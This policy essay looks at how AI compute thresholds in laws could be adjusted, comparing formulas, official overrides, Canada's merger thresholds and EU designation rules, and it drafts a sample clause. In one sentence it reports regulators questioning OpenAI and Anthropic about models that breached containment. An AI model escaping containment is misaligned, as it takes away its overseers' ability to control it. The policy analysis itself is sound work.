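The official with this power might also have little independence. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that under the July text, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation or a fixed term. The secretary could therefore pressure the Under Secretary to exempt a company, but would have to ask Congress to cover a dangerous model below 10^26.

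### Lobbying and growing risk

A downward-only rule removes this danger because it gives no one the power to grant such exemptions. Under such a rule, the EU could have met France and Germany's requests to raise its threshold only by amending the AI Act. A downward-only rule also fits the effect of better algorithms, which reduce the compute needed for a dangerous capability.

If the threshold could only fall, developers would still have reason to lobby, but for delay. Officials might also hesitate more to lower it. A mistaken cut is a modest risk when the next review can reverse it, but it is much harder to defend if thousands of developers must comply with it until the legislature intervenes. An upward-only rule could discourage justified increases for the same reason.

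The starting number also matters more when a threshold can move in only one direction. An upward-only rule works best with a deliberately low first threshold, which officials can raise as they learn that models just above it are harmless. Likewise, a downward-only rule needs a high starting threshold. The FRONTIER Act allows only increases but starts at 10^26, the highest general threshold in any current AI law and ten times the figure Anthropic proposed to Congress. If that turns out to be too high, only Congress can lower it, and Congress took 24 years to change the original merger threshold.

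### What two-way adjustment costs

Two-way adjustment lets officials correct a threshold that is too high or too low, but it makes developers less certain about their future duties. A company planning a training run of 5 × 10^25 operations can't be sure that the law will still exempt such a run next year. Before they fund the model, investors may also want to know whether it will require incident reporting.

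Notice can reduce this uncertainty. Under the FRONTIER Act, a change takes effect at least 180 days after the final regulation is published and applies only to duties that arise after that. The longest typical training runs last about as long, so most developers could finish a run already underway when officials announced a reduction and plan the next one around the new threshold. The bill provides this notice only for increases, where developers need it least. If Congress also allowed reductions, the same delay would address much of the complaint about sudden coverage.

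If efficiency triples each year, a threshold that was correct at the start of a six-month delay will be about 1.7 times too high by the end. Officials could set the new figure based on the efficiency they expect when it takes effect, but their forecast could be wrong. They would also need a faster way to respond to a sudden danger.

The merger threshold has fallen twice under its formula, by about 3 and 2 percent, without obvious difficulty, which suggests that companies can tolerate a threshold that both rises and falls. But a compute threshold could fall by two-thirds or more in a single revision, which would give developers better reasons to object.

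The case for an upward-only rule is much stronger for the dollar figures in the same clause. Inflation reduces the real value of a $50 million revenue test every year, so officials will normally need to raise it. However, a company must pass both the revenue and the spending test to enter a higher tier, and King points out that a research company could spend more than $10 billion before it earns much revenue. A higher revenue figure would keep such a company out of the top tier for longer. This is a smaller risk than the one from the compute figure, because the company would still have basic duties for any model above 10^26. Congress could therefore keep the upward-only power for the dollar amounts and let officials move the compute threshold both ways.

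## Combining a formula with official judgment

If a law allows its threshold to be raised or lowered, drafters still have to decide who or what will change it. A formula changes the threshold on time but takes into account only the quantities it includes. Officials can weigh any evidence, but they often act late or not at all. Drafters can combine the two in several ways, each correcting a different fault.

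A formula with an override produces a new threshold each year, which officials may replace if they have good reason. This lets them respond to new evidence about risk that the formula doesn't take into account. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, for example, officials with an override could have lowered the threshold. The danger is that they override the formula so often that it has little effect on the threshold.

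With a fallback formula, officials choose the number, and the formula applies only if they miss a deadline. If officials do nothing, the formula's figure stands under either a fallback or an override. But an override requires them to justify departing from the formula, while a fallback lets them choose any reasonable number by the deadline. A fallback would have suited the EU, where the Commission has left its threshold unchanged despite repeated requests to revise it. If the AI Act had set a deadline of 2 August 2025, with a tenth of the largest known run as the fallback, the threshold would have risen to about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, because the largest known run was Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before. But France and Germany, which wanted a higher number, would have had less reason to press for a decision. Because a fallback changes who gains from delay, drafters should avoid a formula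 that favors whoever can most easily delay the decision.

A law can also require a review whenever something measurable has changed by a set amount, such as when the third-largest training run has doubled in size since the last decision. If runs grow fourfold a year, officials review the threshold every six months, and if runs stop growing, the law requires no review. This trigger misses progress that comes entirely from better algorithms, however. Drafters would need a second trigger to cover that case, such as when a model trained with a third of the threshold compute matches the test scores that models at the threshold had at the last review. Officials can still leave the threshold unchanged after a review, because a trigger determines only when the review takes place.

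Limiting how much the threshold can change each year protects it against bad data and freak events. If the threshold were set at a tenth of the largest run, Grok 3 would have raised it ninefold. Under a threefold limit, it would have risen from 5 × 10^24 FLOP to 1.5 × 10^25 at the first yearly update and 4.5 × 10^25 at the second, giving officials a year to consider whether one company's run should count for so much. The drawback is that the threshold can also lag behind steady growth. If the formula's figure grows fourfold a year and the limit is threefold, the figure will be about 2.4 times the threshold after three years.

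Legislators don't always want officials to have such powers. An earlier version of California's SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. Amendments replaced this power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, according to the California Assembly's committee analysis, *SB 53*. Legislators who oppose such powers might accept a formula more readily, since they would vote on its limits in advance.

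### Canada's optional formula

Canada has had a mixed clause for merger notifications for years, and its record shows how much depends on what happens when officials do nothing. Companies generally have to notify the Competition Bureau of a merger if the target's Canadian assets, or the revenue from them, exceed a certain amount. Section 110 of the Government of Canada's *Competition Act* (2024) started this amount at C$70 million and gives a formula for later years:

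new threshold = last year's threshold × (GDP in the latest four quarters ÷ GDP in the same quarters a year earlier)

The formula uses gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces within its borders, not adjusted for inflation. The Minister of Industry rounds the result to the nearest million dollars. If the government sets a different amount by regulation, that amount replaces the result.

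The formula's figure doesn't take effect automatically. Last year's threshold stays in force until the Minister publishes a new one, "if the Minister does so at all". The Minister can therefore apply the formula, prescribe another amount or leave the threshold unchanged (Competition Bureau, 2026). Leaving it unchanged requires no regulation, and section 110 doesn't oblige the Minister to give reasons.

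Canada's merger review threshold stayed at its 2019 level of C$96 million in 2020 (Goodman, Walker and colleagues, *Competition Act and Investment Canada Act thresholds for Canadian M&A transactions*, 2020). It fell to C$93 million in 2021, after the pandemic had reduced GDP. The change took effect immediately and was the first decrease in recent memory (Katz and Dinning, *Canadian Threshold for Merger Review on the Decline*, 2021). The threshold has stayed at C$93 million since, and 2026 is the fifth year in a row without a change (Torys, *2026 thresholds for Canadian merger reviews*, 2026). According to JD Supra, the formula would have raised it to C$96 million in 2022 and C$100 million in 2023.

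The formula can raise or lower the threshold, but since 2019 ministers have allowed only one change, a reduction.

The freeze was a policy choice and may have been a good one. The Minister said in 2022 that it "balances GDP growth with growing pressures from inflation", according to Mondaq's *Competition Act premerger notification threshold remains unchanged for 2022*. In 2023 the stated reason was that the Bureau should be able to examine potentially harmful deals fully. The Bureau may review mergers of any size, so a lower threshold only gives it advance notice of more of them. But a government that wanted more notifications could have openly set a lower amount, whereas the freeze let the threshold shrink relative to the economy without anyone having to propose a number.

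Canada's thresholds for reviewing foreign takeovers are a useful comparison because the law requires yearly adjustment. Torys reports that the highest rose about 5 percent in 2026, from C$2.079 billion to C$2.179 billion. The same government, in the same economy, did not raise the threshold that it could choose whether to adjust.

When a Canadian minister skips a year, that year's growth is permanently lost, because the formula starts from last year's threshold, whereas the American one starts from a base year. A 5 percent increase in 2027 would bring the Canadian threshold to about C$98 million, still less than the formula gave for 2023. Skipping five years of 5 percent growth leaves a threshold about 22 percent too low. In a compute law that worked the same way, skipping five years of fourfold annual growth would leave the threshold at 1/1,024 of what it should be. Drafters can avoid this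 by requiring the threshold to be recalculated each year from the size of training runs.

### Exceptions for individual models

Officials can also correct misclassifications one model at a time, without changing the threshold. The EU AI Act lets them cover a model below the threshold or exempt one above it.

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the Commission may designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria in Better Regulation's *Annex XIII* (2024) include the model's size, its training data and the compute or estimated cost of training. The European Commission also mentions test results, the number of users and access to tools. A developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons.

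Officials can't designate a model they don't know about, and developers below the threshold have no duty to notify them. The EU partly solves this with lighter rules for all general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Companies with such models, apart from some open-source developers, must keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. California has no similar lower tier, and its officials can't designate a model below 10^26.

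However, Article 51 of the EU's AI Act requires a designated model to have "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" those of models with high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. A dangerous model therefore becomes harder to designate on capability as better models appear, and the European Commission might have to rely on its impact instead. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission, proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model, because some risks, such as those from biased answers, grow with use.

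A developer whose model is above the threshold can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk when it notifies the Commission, by arguing that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) says the argument must be based on the model's capabilities. The developer has to prove its case, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

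Rebuttal can relieve the developers of a few harmless models of their duties, but it is a slow way to correct a threshold that is far too low. If developers contested a third of the 77 models that Kumar and Manning's median forecast puts above the EU threshold at the end of 2026, officials would have to examine about 26 cases, whereas raising the threshold would take one decision.

No designation or rebuttal decision seems to have become public by early December 2026. The Commission appointed its scientific panel only in June and gained its enforcement powers in August. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 developers in late August. The panel has since contributed questions to requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that breached containment, according to the European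 Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which should reveal any designation. A successful rebuttal would be harder to spot because the model would not appear on the list.

### Models in training when the number changes

Some training runs will be underway whenever the threshold changes. A developer might start a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP in November, when the threshold is 10^26, and finish it in March, after the threshold has fallen to 3.3 × 10^25. The model is exempt if the threshold at the start of the run applies, but if the one at the end applies, the developer has duties that it may not have planned for.

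Using the threshold in force when training starts is fairer to developers, but it gives them a reason to start early. A company that expects a lower threshold could begin a run on a few chips in December and keep adding compute for years. The end of training isn't a clear date either. Since California also counts compute used for later refinement, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes, a model can cross the threshold long after its main run.

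A workable compromise is to apply the threshold in force at the start, but only for a limited time, such as 12 months, and the current threshold after that. American merger law has a similar one-year limit.

Under Article 52, the two-week period for notifying the Commission can begin before training does, because it also runs from when a developer learns that its model will reach the threshold. This gives officials early warning. If the threshold could change, the law would have to specify which threshold developers should plan for. A developer might announce a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP when the threshold is 10^26, then finish it after the threshold has risen to 3 × 10^26. If the threshold at the start counts, the developer's duties continue even though the run is below the new threshold.

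Models already on the market need their own rule when the threshold falls. The European Commission says that the duties that began on 2 August 2025 apply only from 2 August 2027 to models that were already on the market. Two years was reasonable for an entirely new law but would be much too long for a threshold that changes every year, because the threshold would change again before the duties began. The period could also depend on the duty, since a developer can send a notification within two weeks but may need months to write a risk framework or hire an auditor.

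### A sample clause

The clause below is an illustration and does not come from any law or bill. It ties the threshold to the third-largest developer's biggest training run, so that no company can raise it alone.

1. The compute threshold is 10^26 operations until the first change under this clause takes effect.
2. By 31 October each year, the agency shall publish a new threshold equal to one-tenth of the third-largest training run that developers have reported. The agency shall count only each developer's largest run and shall treat affiliated companies as one developer.
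3. The new threshold may not be more than three times the previous year's threshold or less than one-third of it.
4. The threshold may never be below 10^25 or above 10^27 operations.
5. The agency may at any time replace the resulting figure with another that paragraph 4 allows, if it publishes its evidence and reasons. The replacement lasts for one year, and the agency shall disregard it when applying paragraph 3 to later years.
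6. If the agency publishes no figure by 31 October, the national audit office shall calculate and publish the figure under paragraphs 2 to 4 within 30 days.
7. A new threshold takes effect on 1 June. In an urgent case, a replacement under paragraph 5 takes effect 30 days after publication.
8. A developer shall compare a model's training compute with the threshold in force when training began. If training continues for more than 12 months, the developer shall use the threshold then in force.

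Under paragraph 6, the formula's figure takes effect if officials do nothing, which reverses the Canadian default. The paragraph involves the audit office because developers' reports would probably be confidential, so outsiders couldn't calculate the threshold if the agency published nothing.

Under paragraph 5, officials have to defend an override again every year. Later calculations don't include the override, so overriding the formula for a year doesn't permanently erase growth the way a freeze does in Canada. However, the threshold can change by more than a factor of three at once when an override ends.

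The clause depends on complete reports. By Epoch AI's public estimates, a tenth of the third-ranked company's largest run is 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the clause's floor. If the formula used only those estimates, the threshold would fall from 10^26 to 10^25 over three years, even if unreported runs were growing quickly. A legislature should therefore collect at least a year of audited reports before the formula takes effect.

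### Three cases

These cases all start with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a third-largest run of 10^27 FLOP, so the formula initially gives the same threshold. The table shows the threshold after each yearly update with no override.

| What happens | First update | Second update | Third update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs grow fourfold a year | 3 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^26 | 10^27 |
| Runs stay flat while efficiency triples each year | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
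| The third-largest run falls to 3 × 10^26 and stays there | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |

If the compute used in the largest runs grows fourfold a year, the formula alone would set the threshold at 4 × 10^26, 1.6 × 10^27 and 6.4 × 10^27 at the first three updates. The yearly limit keeps it lower at the first two updates, and the ceiling keeps it at 10^27 at the third. By then the threshold is one sixty-fourth of the third-largest run instead of a tenth. A tenfold rise is already a lot to allow without a new vote, so officials can't go above the ceiling, and the threshold stays at 10^27 unless the legislature decides to raise it.

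Officials may still need the override in this case to keep the threshold from rising. If the threshold and efficiency both triple each year, a model at the threshold after two years has 81 times the effective compute of a model at the original threshold. If tests find dangerous abilities in models that the rising threshold would exempt, officials should keep the threshold lower.

The override is essential if training runs stay the same size while methods improve. The formula would leave the threshold at 10^26, but after three years a model trained with that much compute would have 27 times the effective compute it would have had at the start. To hold capability constant, officials would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds each year, and the third cut would take it below the floor of 10^25. They would have to stop at the floor and ask the legislature to lower it, or to give them the power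 to designate individual models, as the EU does.

The figure for the third-largest run might fall because an audit corrects a report or because two of the top three developers merge. If it fell to 3 × 10^26, the formula would lower the threshold to 3 × 10^25, but the yearly limit would allow a first reduction only to 3.3 × 10^25. Officials need not override a reduction that follows from an audit correcting an overstated run, but they should override one caused by a merger, because no model has become more dangerous. Otherwise a start-up that spends about $12 million on a training run could come under the law because two much larger companies had merged.

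### Signs that the clause is failing

A legislature could require the agency to report each year on the following signs of trouble:

- The threshold stays at its floor or ceiling, or moves by the full yearly limit, two years in a row. The limits are then setting the number instead of the formula.
- Officials override the formula in the same direction year after year. If they have good reasons, the legislature should change the formula.
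- Officials designate many models below the threshold or accept many rebuttals from developers above it. A few such cases each year are normal, but dozens suggest that the number is wrong.
- Models below the threshold do as well on tests of dangerous abilities as models above it. Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 Claude models suggests that the American laws may already have this problem.
- Many training runs finish just below the threshold, which suggests that developers are planning around it.
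- Audits keep changing the size of the third-largest run by a factor of two or more. The reports are then too unreliable for a formula.
- The audit office has to publish the threshold because the agency missed its deadline. If this happens more than once, the agency probably lacks the staff or the will to use the override when it matters.
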